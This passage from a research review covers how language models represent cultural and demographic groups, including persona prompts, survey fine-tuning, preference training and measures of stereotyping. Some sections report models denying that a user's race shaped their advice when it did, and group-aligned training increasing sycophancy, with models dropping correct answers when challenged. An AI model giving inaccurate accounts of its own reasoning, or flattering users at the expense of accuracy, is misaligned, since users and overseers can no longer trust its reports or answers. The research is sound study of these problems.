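H is the distribution of answers from people in that country who took the survey in that language. B is the model's answer when the prompt is in English and names no country, and R is its answer to the prompt under test. For questions with ordered options, d is the average number of steps between the model's answer and people's answers, divided by the largest possible number of steps.

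If a model answers "disagree" by default to the question about caring for an ill parent, its distance from the Taiwanese answers is 0.46. If a prompt changes its answer to "agree", the distance falls to 0.15, a gain of about 0.3. No single answer can bring the distance below 0.15, because people in Taiwan gave different answers.

The table gives the average gains. For the language-only version, H covers everyone who took the survey in that language.

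| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting worked best for three of the four models. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, it beat the persona prompt in all 13 pairs. The gains are still modest. GPT-5.4's average distance fell by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270, although some of the remaining distance reflects disagreement among people that no single answer could match. Gemini's score excludes the 21% of forecasting questions for which it gave no usable answer, often because it refused.

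Claude's answers moved further from its default when it made a forecast than when it was given only the user's country (0.209 against 0.150), but they ended up no closer to people's answers. A developer who checks only whether a country label changes the output could mistake this change for successful steering.

The low scores for the user's country are not necessarily a fault. Each question ended by telling an unsure model to choose "the closest option that best matches your view", and a user who says where she is from and then asks for the model's view has not asked what people in her country think. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much the same sentence about where she is from would change a model's advice. It did change the advice of two of the three chatbots in Jeripity Venkata's test. The forecasting prompt had the same ending, although "your view" makes little sense there,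 and this may have lowered the scores.

Forecasting improved most on questions about religion and science, gaining 0.187 for both GPT-5.4 and Qwen and 0.175 for Gemini. Claude's clearest improvement was also in this category. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also gained more than 0.1 on work and the economy. The individual questions with the largest gains included belief in God and the choice between freedom and security.

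Predictions hardly improved on questions about trust in institutions, fair elections and holding officials accountable for corruption, and some got worse. GPT-5.4 predicted much more trust in India than people there reported, and missed the unusually high trust that people in China reported. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be more optimistic about science than the world average, but they are less optimistic. The models seem to have learned the contrasts that people often write about, such as how religious different countries are, better than what people in those countries think of their courts and elections.

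The same pattern appears across countries. Jordan had the largest forecasting gain for three of the models, and gains were also large for Egypt, India and China. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained between 0.010 and 0.025, and Qwen's forecasts were worse than its default. When a model's default is already close to a country's answers, steering can improve the forecast only slightly and can easily overshoot.

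Training models for a particular language did not solve the problem. Jais, an Arabic model, lost 0.022 on average when forecasting answers from three Arab countries, while the four general models gained between 0.036 and 0.121. The Hindi model Airavata did about as well as Claude on India but much worse than GPT-5.4. Jais and Airavata are far smaller than the general models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of local training data.

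### How wording changes the portrayal

Survey questions show only which option a persona picks. Lutz and colleagues also had five open models write self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity. They looked for "marked" words, which appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group of white people or men.

Self-descriptions for Black personas used words like "resilience" and "strength", and those for Middle Eastern personas used "faith" and "heritage". White men also had marked words, including "beer", "computer" and "honesty". The descriptions of nonbinary people were the most similar to one another and had the largest number of marked words, many of them about gender. Real people rarely introduce themselves mainly through their demographic group.

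Small changes in the prompt had large effects. When the prompt used an explicit label and the "Think of a" format, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of the Hispanic self-descriptions in a language other than English, although the prompt was entirely in English. When the same label appeared in an interview format, the model wrote all of them in English. Across the five models, interviews and surnames both produced fewer marked words and more varied descriptions. Lutz and colleagues had expected explicit labels to trigger more stereotypes, because such labels may appear more often in training text alongside claims about the whole group.

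Surnames may succeed simply because the model does not connect them with the group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked GPT-5.2 to infer users' race. It identified users as Black in 99.3% of cases when the prompt said so, but in only 9% to 36% when the prompt gave a first name common among Black Americans. If a model ignores a name, it avoids stereotyping the person but also fails to represent the group. Names can also point to the wrong group. In the study by Lutz and colleagues, the model described "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", whose surname is associated with Black Americans, as a history enthusiast from Paris.

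The interview format states the traits outright, so this explanation does not apply to it. It also brought answers to opinion polls slightly closer to those of real groups. For the best model, OLMo-2-7B, the average distance fell from 0.14 to 0.12 when the interview used explicit labels, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The format made almost no difference when it used surnames. These tests were all in English and used American groups, so the advice to use interviews may not hold for a persona from Taiwan.

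### Why some countries come out worse

Jian and colleagues measured how well models imitate people from different countries. They tested nine open models from 2023 and 2024 on 160 World Values Survey questions and compared the whole distribution of answers for each group. Accuracy was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

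The models did better on Australia, North America and Europe than on Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. For most models, accuracy also rose with a country's income, internet use and quality of government. These factors tend to go together, so the correlations cannot show which one matters. A likely reason for the pattern is that people in rich countries produce more of the text that models learn from.

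Most of the differences were fairly small. For GLM-4-9B, the most accurate model, the standard deviation across countries was 0.036 on a mean of 0.739, or about 5%. But the errors on some questions were very large. More than 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, compared with about 60% of Americans. GLM-4-9B predicted around 40% for both. On more than half of all questions, its answers for Iraq were closer to real Americans' answers than to real Iraqis' answers.

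Accuracy for Jordan is among the lowest here, yet Jordan had the largest forecasting gains for three of the models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested. Both results can be true because a gain measures how far a prompt moves a model from its default. When a country's answers are far from that default, the model has more room to move, but its error may still be larger than for other countries. The models, questions and prompts also differed between the studies.

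The language of the prompt can greatly affect the answers. When Qwen2.5-72B was prompted in English to answer as Jordanians and choose between freedom and security, it put all its probability on freedom. In Arabic, it put 79% on security, closer to the real figure of 90%. Such improvements were uneven, and for some models they helped speakers of one language but not others.

Giving the model more than a label helped more reliably. Jian and colleagues added the group's real answers to three related survey questions to the prompt. When a simple keyword search chose the questions, GLM-4-9B's differences between countries shrank by almost half, and accuracy rose for most models. Letting the model expand the search query sometimes removed the benefit, because its assumptions influenced which answers it received. This approach needs survey data on the group, so it helps least with communities that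 nobody has surveyed.

In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the American default inside three open models. While a model processes a prompt, its internal state is a large set of numbers. The researchers recorded this state just before the model answered, with and without the country's name in the prompt, for 9,261 everyday situations in 75 countries.

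Naming the United States changed the state least in all three models, so each model's state with no country in the prompt was already close to its state with "United States" in the prompt. The further a country's name moved the state, the more it improved the advice, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Naming countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey also tended to produce similar states, though the correlations were weaker (0.28 to 0.52).

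Arif and colleagues then added false norms to the prompt, such as a statement that people in Thailand generally criticise others directly. With only the country's name, 58% to 75% of the models' answers matched the documented norm, compared with 16% to 43% when the false norm was added. Blocking the models' access to the false statement partway through processing restored most of the correct answers, so the models still contained the correct information. A written description of a group can therefore correct a model's default, but a mistaken one can override correct information that the model would otherwise have used.

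### Membership the user never stated

A model can adapt to a group even when nobody has mentioned one, for example by guessing a user's culture from their name. Chatbots can learn names from memory features or a pasted CV. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) studied how models adapt their replies when a prompt mentions the user's name, and found that they made significant assumptions about users' cultural backgrounds for several cultures. Such a guess can be wrong, since people take a spouse's name, migrate, and name children after film stars. Even a correct guess can lead the model to treat someone with several backgrounds as having only one.

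Passing remarks can have the same effect. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, wrote 14,000 artificial conversations covering 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or social class. In some, the simulated user never stated their group but asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with it, such as miso soup or beer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the user's group from the model's internal state.

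After six rounds of topics stereotyped as Asian, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4% after neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. A probe can detect information in the model's internal state even if the model doesn't use it, but some replies also changed. After a conversation on the stereotyped topics, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture", with Korean street food and K-pop.

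In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) studied how a user's race affects practical recommendations. They sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven models, asking for American universities or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some users stated their race, while others only hinted at it, for example by mentioning that they volunteered with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The researchers used official statistics to calculate the share of people of the user's race in each recommended place.

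Stating a race did the most to move recommendations toward places with more people of that race, but the hints did so too. Dialect alone had little effect on the racial makeup of the recommended places, although it did change the descriptions. Hispanic users were shown "chef-friendly" neighbourhoods and Asian users "foodie-friendly" ones.

In tests by Tonneau and colleagues, dialect had a larger and less predictable effect. They varied 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and legal rights, where the right answer did not depend on race or gender. The changes caused by one kind of cue, such as a name, were almost the same for Black and white users (a correlation of 0.98), while those caused by different cues for the same group were much less alike (0.66). In eight of nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues produced racial differences in opposite directions. In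 *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues tested six cues on seven models and also found that the choice of cue can change conclusions about bias. So an audit that tests only names cannot establish how a chatbot treats Black users in general.

### Why a hidden guess is hard to correct

If a developer's prompt says the user is from Taiwan when she actually grew up in Peru, someone can find the line and change it. If the model guesses her background instead, there is no line to change, because the guess exists only as a pattern in the model's internal state. The user may not know that it affected her answer.

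Asking a model whether a user's race affected its recommendations does not reliably reveal whether it did. After models gave recommendations, Kantharuban and colleagues asked, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When users had only hinted at their race, the models answered yes in at most 7.7% of cases. Even when the models answered no, their recommendations for users who were not white differed from the default. For Black users who got a "no" from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the places it had suggested averaged 17.1% Black residents, against 12.5% when the request gave no clue to race. The model generates its answer to the follow-up question as new text predicted from the conversation, so that answer may not describe how it produced the recommendations.

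Stating their group at the start helps users, but doesn't always stop the model from inferring a stereotyped one. Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested users who stated one group and then talked about things associated with another. For several groups, including nonbinary users, the probe read the stereotyped group from Gemma's internal state more often (56% to 74% of the time) than the stated one (24% to 39%). If such a user asked the model directly about their gender, it would rarely name the wrong one, so the user would have no reason to correct it.

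The researchers could correct this by pushing the model's internal state toward the group the user had stated. The model then treated that group as the most likely one in more than 77% of conversations. But when users had not stated a group and the researchers pushed the state toward "no information", some replies mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The correction worked only when someone knew the user's group, and it requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have.

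When Tonneau and colleagues asked OLMo-2-7B to identify users' race, it never identified them as Black from African American English. Yet it showed the largest differences in advice of the three models when requests used that dialect. It may have responded to the wording itself, so there may sometimes be no guess about the user to correct.

Removing every clue to a user's identity would not make recommendations neutral. In the study by Kantharuban and colleagues, users who revealed nothing got recommendations close to those for white users. A Black user who wants different recommendations has to state her race, and may then get a very narrow choice. The neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended to such users were home to only 7.8% of the Black residents of the three cities.

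## Training on a group's answers

A developer can collect answers or ratings from members of the group and use them to steer the model, instead of relying on a label in the prompt. The table lists the main ways to do this, along with a related method that learns from a community's writing.

| Method | Input | Objective | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved examples | Requests, with replies that members have rated | Find examples that predict how the group would rate replies to a new request | A reply from an unchanged model that has the examples in its prompt |
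| Fine-tuning on survey data | Survey questions, a description of the group and members' answers | Make the members' answers more probable | An answer, or a probability for each option |
| Preference training | Pairs of replies, one of which the group prefers | Raise the probability of the preferred reply relative to the other | Chatbot replies that lean toward the group's preferences |
| Community models | Text from each community | Predict that text | Comments for a main model to use in its answer |

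### Choosing examples by what a group cares about

Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. Developers usually choose the examples most similar to the user's request, but these may concern something the group has no strong feelings about. *SPICA* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) therefore also uses the group's ratings to choose examples.

For each request in the collection, a model writes five kinds of reply: a polite refusal, a brief factual answer, a detailed factual answer, an overview of several perspectives, and an opinion. Members of the group rate how appropriate each reply is, from 1 to 5. The method calculates two numbers for each request, stability and contrast. Stability is the negative of the variance among members' ratings of the same reply, averaged over the replies. Contrast is the variance among one member's ratings of the different replies,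 averaged over the members.

Suppose two members rate a refusal and an opinion. If both give the refusal 1 and the opinion 5, contrast is 4 and stability is 0, its highest possible value. If both give each answer a 3, stability is still 0, but contrast is also 0 because neither member prefers one answer to the other. If one gives 1 and 5 and the other gives 5 and 1, contrast is 4 but stability is −4. The method combines contrast and stability with similarity, using weights fitted to the ratings. Since the design is meant to favour stable examples, questions that divide the group are less likely to be used in training.

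Chen and colleagues tested this on four American groups, defined by party and by whether people regularly took part in religious activities. They collected ratings from 544 people, and another 120 judged the final replies. When GPT-4o received examples chosen by similarity alone, both Democratic groups rated its replies higher than the unsteered ones (by 0.11 and 0.13 points out of 5), but both Republican groups rated them lower (by 0.07 and 0.11). With *SPICA*, all four groups rated the steered replies higher, by 0.05 to 0.10 points.

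The evidence for this improvement is weak. The average advantage over similarity alone was only 0.053 points and was not statistically significant. Of the four groups, only non-religious Republicans had a statistically significant gain (p = 0.044). The stability scores are also rough, because the design guaranteed only two raters per group for each scenario.

### Fine-tuning on the whole distribution

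Survey data can teach a model how a group's answers are divided. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, gave models a question and a description of an American group, such as people living in the South. They trained the models to minimise

L = Σₐ p_H(a) log [p_H(a) / p_M(a)],

averaged over questions and groups. Here p_H(a) is the share of the group that chose option a, and p_M(a) is the model's probability for it. The loss is zero only when the two distributions match.

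In the earlier example, the group split 60/25/15 between the eldest child staying, taking the job and letting her parents decide. A model that puts 98% on "stay" and 1% on each of the others has a loss of 0.92. A model with no information about the group, which gives each option a third, has a loss of 0.16. This training therefore penalises a model heavily for giving minority answers too little probability, whereas exact-match scoring rewards it for always giving the majority answer.

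Suh and colleagues trained the models on answers to 3,229 Pew Research Center questions, then tested them on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. They measured how far the predicted answers were from the real ones along the response scale. For Llama-3-70B, the distance was 0.160 with the best prompt and 0.096 after training. Assigning equal probability to every option would have given 0.208, and the typical distance between two samples of real respondents was 0.033. Across models and tests, training reduced the distance by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternatives. Predictions also improved for groups that were not in the training data.

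This makes it a good method for forecasting a survey, though not for advising one person.

### Closer to people, but less varied

Fine-tuning on individual answers can bring a model's answers closer to people's on average while making its personas more alike. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six small open models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They used 31 survey items and 20 respondents per country, then tested the models on the answers of 80 other respondents per country. Each prompt described one respondent by country, region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status.

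For questions with n ordered options, the similarity of two answers is

S = 1 − |difference in position| / (n − 1).

For other questions, S is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not. The alignment score is the average similarity between a persona's answers and those of the person it portrays. The diversity score is the average of 1 − S for pairs of personas from different countries. Both are multiplied by 100.

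After training, alignment rose by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity started between 17.5 and 31.2, compared with 37.9 among people, and fell below 11 in every case. People chose an average of 3.61 different options per question, while the trained models chose between 1.06 and 1.71.

The diversity score compares only personas from different countries, so a model could score well while giving everyone in Nigeria one answer and everyone in Australia another. The human figure is harder to interpret because it compares individuals, so it includes ordinary disagreement as well as differences between countries. If two countries were each split evenly between yes and no, their people would score 50 even though the countries did not differ.

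Zhang, Xu and Zhang set the temperature to zero, which probably exaggerated the loss of diversity because each persona always gave its most probable answer. A model that put 55% on "agree" for one persona and 95% for another would answer "agree" for both, and the diversity score would record no difference. The untrained models also answered at temperature zero, so the drop is real, but the underlying probabilities may have stayed more varied than the answers.

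This cannot be the full explanation. A version of Gemma 2 trained without the American and Australian data had a diversity score of 0.5, meaning it gave almost the same answer to each question for every country. The questions included how often people attend religious services, and the most common answer to that surely differs between Nigeria and Australia.

Some of the trained models' answers did not even match the majority's. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, nearly all the models always chose "Do not trust very much", while 53.8% of people chose "Trust somewhat". Zhang, Xu and Zhang suggest that the models defaulted to an option close to most people's views. But "Trust somewhat" would have been closer to people's answers on average, so their suggestion does not explain the models' choice.

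They also propose, as a deeper cause, that training favours "low-rank" solutions. These represent information using few independent patterns, so distinctions between cultures could get lost. To test this, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every question, before and after training. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the original neurons were still on the list after training, and for most models the newly active set was less than half the size of the original.

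The test is indirect, because a count of active neurons does not measure rank. The uniform answers could also be causing the narrower activity, rather than the reverse, since a model that responds the same way to every persona may need fewer neurons. Zhang, Xu and Zhang say they have not established causation. Another reason for doubt is that Suh and colleagues trained their models with LoRA, a technique that makes only low-rank changes to a model, and the models still came closer to whole distributions of answers. The training target and the way researchers read the answers may matter more than any limit on what a model can represent.

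### Whose ratings, and what happens to disagreement

Preference training uses judgments of replies instead of survey answers. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), works without a separate reward model. It trains the model to make this probability high:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ(β [log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

Here y⁺ is the preferred reply to request x, y⁻ is the other reply, π is the probability the model in training gives a reply, and π₀ is the probability the original model gives it. The constant β controls how close the model stays to the original. Training raises the preferred reply's probability relative to the other's, compared with the original model.

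Raters can only choose among the replies they see. If every reply to a grieving user is secular, a religious rater can't show that they would prefer one that mentions faith. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary sampling of a model's candidate replies limits what it can learn from varied raters, so they deliberately generated replies that differed from one another for the Community Alignment dataset.

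In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how the choice of raters affects the trained model. They collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five replies to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness.

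Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% higher on emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black participants 44% higher than white participants. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. Agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

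Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models separately on each group's ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants'.

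This result doesn't show that training on white raters' ratings produced a better chatbot, because GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies, and its scores for emotional awareness may match some groups' judgments more closely than others'. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but in a fair test, Black raters would judge the model trained on their own ratings.

How the researchers combined conflicting ratings had a larger effect. At least two people had rated each reply, and they disagreed in about 85% of cases. The table shows how much each way of handling disagreement reduced toxicity compared with no training.

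| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, since requiring full agreement discards most of the replies. But the average rating worked much better than one rater's rating, even though both give one number per reply, so the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation.

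The table does not show that dissenters get a model that reflects their views. Averaging was nearly as effective as keeping every rating, even though it removes almost as much disagreement as a majority vote does. Effectiveness also meant lower toxicity by one judge's standard, a goal many of the raters may have shared.

### Side effects outside the training task

Training a model on a group's opinions can change how it treats people on unrelated matters. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four small models to 13 American groups, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They looked for changes in sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

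The researchers had a model rewrite Pew survey questions as casual requests for an opinion and write replies arguing for each of the survey's options. They labelled replies for the group's most common answer as preferred and replies for any other option as rejected, even if a large minority had chosen it. They compared DPO with fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone and with a one-line persona prompt, which made 156 adapted versions in all.

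On new questions, the untrained models took the group's most common position about 40% of the time. This rate averaged 41% with a persona prompt, 45% with fine-tuning and 47% with DPO. With the same amount of training, DPO raised this rate by about 13 percentage points for Democrats but only 7 for Republicans, and by 9 for women but 3 for men. The differences by education and income were too uncertain to interpret.

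The tests of sycophancy did not mention any group. In one, the models replied to Reddit posts in which people asked if they had behaved badly. Other users had judged that they had. Another model rated how much each reply affirmed the poster, accepted the poster's account of events and avoided a plain judgment. In the other tests, a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question or asked "Are you sure?" after the model had answered.

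With DPO, the target group clearly affected how much the models affirmed authors and how often they abandoned correct answers when challenged. Training on Republicans' answers reduced affirmation in all four models, and training on Democrats' answers increased it in three. When challenged, the Democratic versions switched from a correct to an incorrect answer on an average of 10% of questions, and the Republican versions on 13%. The target group had no clear effect on the other four measures.

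Fine-tuning made replies blunter in all 52 cases, by more than a full point on a five-point scale. DPO matched the groups' opinions better than fine-tuning did and changed the style of replies much less. The persona prompt hardly improved the match, but it shifted behaviour about as much as DPO did.

Some of these changes are probably not sycophancy. In one post, a man had left work for five hours while his grandmother was in hospital. His supervisor later accused him of taking advantage, so he cut his lunch break short. The Democratic version excused him and blamed the employer, while the Republican version defended workplace rules. The most similar training question asked whether people had reduced their working hours to balance work and family. Democrats most often answered yes, and Republicans most often answered no. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the models may have carried over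 a view about work and family without becoming more or less eager to please.

That question also shows a problem with the training data. Respondents report what they have done, but the method treats the most common answer as a position and trains a chatbot to argue for it. Someone who never cut her hours may have wanted to but been unable to afford it.

Ali and colleagues found that training on toxicity ratings did not significantly change emotional awareness, and that training on emotional awareness ratings did not significantly change toxicity. This is compatible with the results of Zhao and colleagues, because they tested more kinds of behaviour and trained on replies written to argue for one side. However, Zhao and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the differences between groups might change if they repeated the training. Four separate models agreed on the clearest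 results, which makes chance a less likely explanation for them.

### Consulting a model for each community

A developer can train a small model for each community and have the main model use their outputs, leaving the main model itself unchanged. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) introduced this design in *Modular Pluralism*, training six community models on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and Reddit posts. These texts show what people in a community write or read, which may differ from what most members would say in a survey.

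The main model uses the community models differently for each form of pluralism. To give a range of reasonable answers, it summarises comments from all of them. To represent one perspective, it picks the comment that fits best and bases its reply on that. To match a population, it calculates a separate probability distribution dᵢ after reading each community's comment, and the system combines them:

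d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ

Each weight wᵢ is community i's share of the population. If a community with 60% of the population leads the main model to agree with a statement with probability 0.9, and a community with the other 40% leads it to agree with probability 0.2, the combined probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

Developers can add a community without retraining the main model. When Feng and colleagues added a model trained on descriptions of African cultures, the distance between the system's answers and survey answers from Nigeria and Kenya fell by an average of 6.7%. When ChatGPT summarised the communities' comments, its answers covered 29.0% of the relevant values, compared with 19.3% for the best alternative. But the main model still strongly influences the result. Across five models, the final answers reflected only about half of the communities' comments, and about a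 third of the sentences in those answers used nothing from the comments.

The method did badly when Suh and colleagues used it to predict the distribution of American groups' survey answers. On the General Social Survey, its predictions were a distance of 0.279 from the real answers, worse than the 0.208 scored by giving every option the same probability. People who post online are not a representative sample, and a comment that argues for one view may push the main model too far toward it. Feng and colleagues also warn that a badly chosen set of communities could reinforce stereotypes.

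*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for chatbots with several voices, treats this design as part of their technical foundation. The paper proposes showing users distinct voices that they can challenge, rather than blending the communities' comments into one summary.

### Communities that people choose to join

Party and nationality are broad labels, while people in the same online forum have at least chosen a common activity. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) tested how well 17 models serve such communities, using 12,149 test cases from 6,919 Reddit communities. Each model received a profile of the community that GPT-4o had written from popular posts and comments.

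When asked which of several comments a community would like best, the most accurate model, DeepSeek-V3, was right 40% of the time, compared with 39% for GPT-4o and 37% for Grok-4. There were four options on average, so guessing would be right about a quarter of the time. The models did worse on small communities. They were also poor at predicting how support was divided among the comments, with a rank correlation of at most 0.17 with actual support. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

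Models were much better at naming the community when they were given a post, some comments and each comment's popularity. GPT-4o was right 84% of the time. But it kept 92% of that accuracy when Lin and Wei removed the popularity data, so it was mostly relying on the community's topics and language. A chatbot could therefore sound like a member of a community without reflecting what its members approve of.

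Votes are an imperfect measure of approval. Reddit provides only the difference between positive and negative votes, so Lin and Wei had to estimate the totals. Votes also depend on how many people see a comment, and they leave out members who read without voting.

Training on a community's votes works better than describing the community in a prompt. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities to measure how often a model ranked a highly rated comment above a low-rated one from the same collection, where guessing would be right half the time. The best prompted model, GPT-4o, scored 62%, even when given the community's description and the comment being answered. A small text classifier trained separately for each community scored 74%. With simple prompts, the large models missed more than 80% of the comments that communities valued.

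Goyal and colleagues conclude that models need training specific to each community, but the same classifier scored 73% when they trained a single version on all 15 communities together. Most of its advantage over prompting therefore came from training on votes, and training separately for each community added little. The pooled classifier may still have learned some local preferences, because a comment's topic often reveals which community it comes from.

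## Measuring whether models flatten or stereotype groups

Most of the scores described so far measure how closely a model's answers match a group's. When they do not match, a developer also needs to know what went wrong, because a model can misrepresent a group in at least four ways.

Suppose a model plays many people from Taiwan and China and answers the question about caring for an ill parent on the scale from 1 to 5. Real answers average 3.81 in Taiwan, with a standard deviation of 0.93, and 4.59 in China. The model's answers average 3.4 for Taiwan, with a standard deviation of only 0.3, and 4.8 for China.

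| Failure | Measure | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong average | Model's mean minus the group's mean | −0.41 for Taiwan, +0.21 for China |
| Too little spread within a group | Model's standard deviation divided by the group's | 0.3/0.93 = 0.32 |
| Exaggerated distance between groups | Distance between the model's group means divided by the real distance | 1.4/0.78 = 1.8 |
| Demeaning or exoticising content | Comparison of the model's text with what members write about themselves | The numbers do not show it |

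For the two ratios, 1 means the model matches people. A distance ratio below 1 is also an error, because the model flattens the differences between groups. The failures can occur separately. For example, a model may choose the right answers but explain them with clichés.

The average alone can be misleading. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries were close together, near the middle of almost every value dimension. Such a model has a small error for any country whose real scores are near the middle, even if it has learned nothing about that country. The paper therefore combines the error with a measure of how far a model's answers differ from the global average.

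### Members and outsiders

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) looked for several of these failures in free text. They compared answers from 3,200 people with those of four models from 2023 (GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B). The study covered 16 American identities based on race, gender, age or disability, including combinations such as "Black woman". Some questions were about what it is like to have that identity in America, and others were about political issues or whether a message was toxic. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would.

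Wang and colleagues expected the models to sound like people imitating a group they don't belong to. Training text rarely records who wrote it, so a model cannot easily learn how blind people write. It can learn from passages that mention blind people, but sighted people may have written most of those. When GPT-4 wrote about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it focused on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

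The researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They checked whether a model's answer was closer to the nearest answer by a member of the group or to the nearest imitation. Applying this measure and five others to four models gave 24 comparisons per identity for the question about life in America. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, so text that does mention it often comes from others.

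On politics, there were 48 comparisons per identity. The models were closer to the imitations in 32 of these for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. The toxicity question and a similar task showed no such effect.

These counts are less decisive than they look because all six measures assess the same answers. In many cases, members' own answers also did not differ significantly from outsiders' imitations, so it hardly matters which of them a model resembles. The evidence is strongest for non-binary people and people with impaired vision, for whom the pattern held in answers about both life in America and politics.

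### Does training flatten groups?

All four models also gave less varied answers than people did, for nearly every identity and measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Wang and colleagues blame the way developers train language models, which rewards a model for making likely text more probable. They predict that newer models will have the same problem unless the training changes.

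The finding is solid for these models, but the explanation is incomplete. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies, as is the loss that Suh and colleagues used for survey answers. A model could learn a group's disagreements from this loss if it had enough text by the group's members and a way to recognise that text. The flattening within groups may instead come from a lack of such text or from later training.

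Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, provide some evidence that later training matters. They measured how far apart a model's internal states were for different personas as they added traits such as education and decision style step by step. The distance shrank as the personas became more detailed, even though more detail might be expected to make them easier to tell apart. It fell by about 59% in a version of Qwen-72B trained to follow instructions, compared with roughly 35% in the version without that training.

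Wang and colleagues also object that identity prompts essentialise. A prompt that gives only a person's race implies that race explains her answers. Some developers use such prompts just to get a wider range of ideas, for example about how people might misuse an app. The researchers therefore compared identities with other personas, including star signs, personality types and random biographies ("i have a cat named george"). Every model could produce its widest range of responses without race, gender, age or disability, so developers can leave these identities out, at least for brainstorming. The random biographies did best on most models, although on one measure this was partly because the answers repeated details from the biography.

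One partial remedy the researchers tested was replacing "a Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre. This often moved answers closer to those of Black participants, but White names helped less. As with the surnames that Lutz and colleagues tested, the models may not have connected these names with White people.

The other remedy was to raise the temperature. At 1.4, GPT-4 used as varied a range of words as people did, but only because it had started to write nonsense. Its responses still varied less in meaning than people's did.

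Models may also flatten some groups more than others. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 short texts, such as stories and biographies, about American men and women of four racial or ethnic groups. They used embeddings to measure how similar the texts about each group were. Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than texts about White Americans, by 0.33, 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations. The difference between women and men was only 0.04. The study shows that the model treated the groups unequally, but not how varied the texts should have been, because it had no human-written texts for comparison.

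### Closer to the group than the user is

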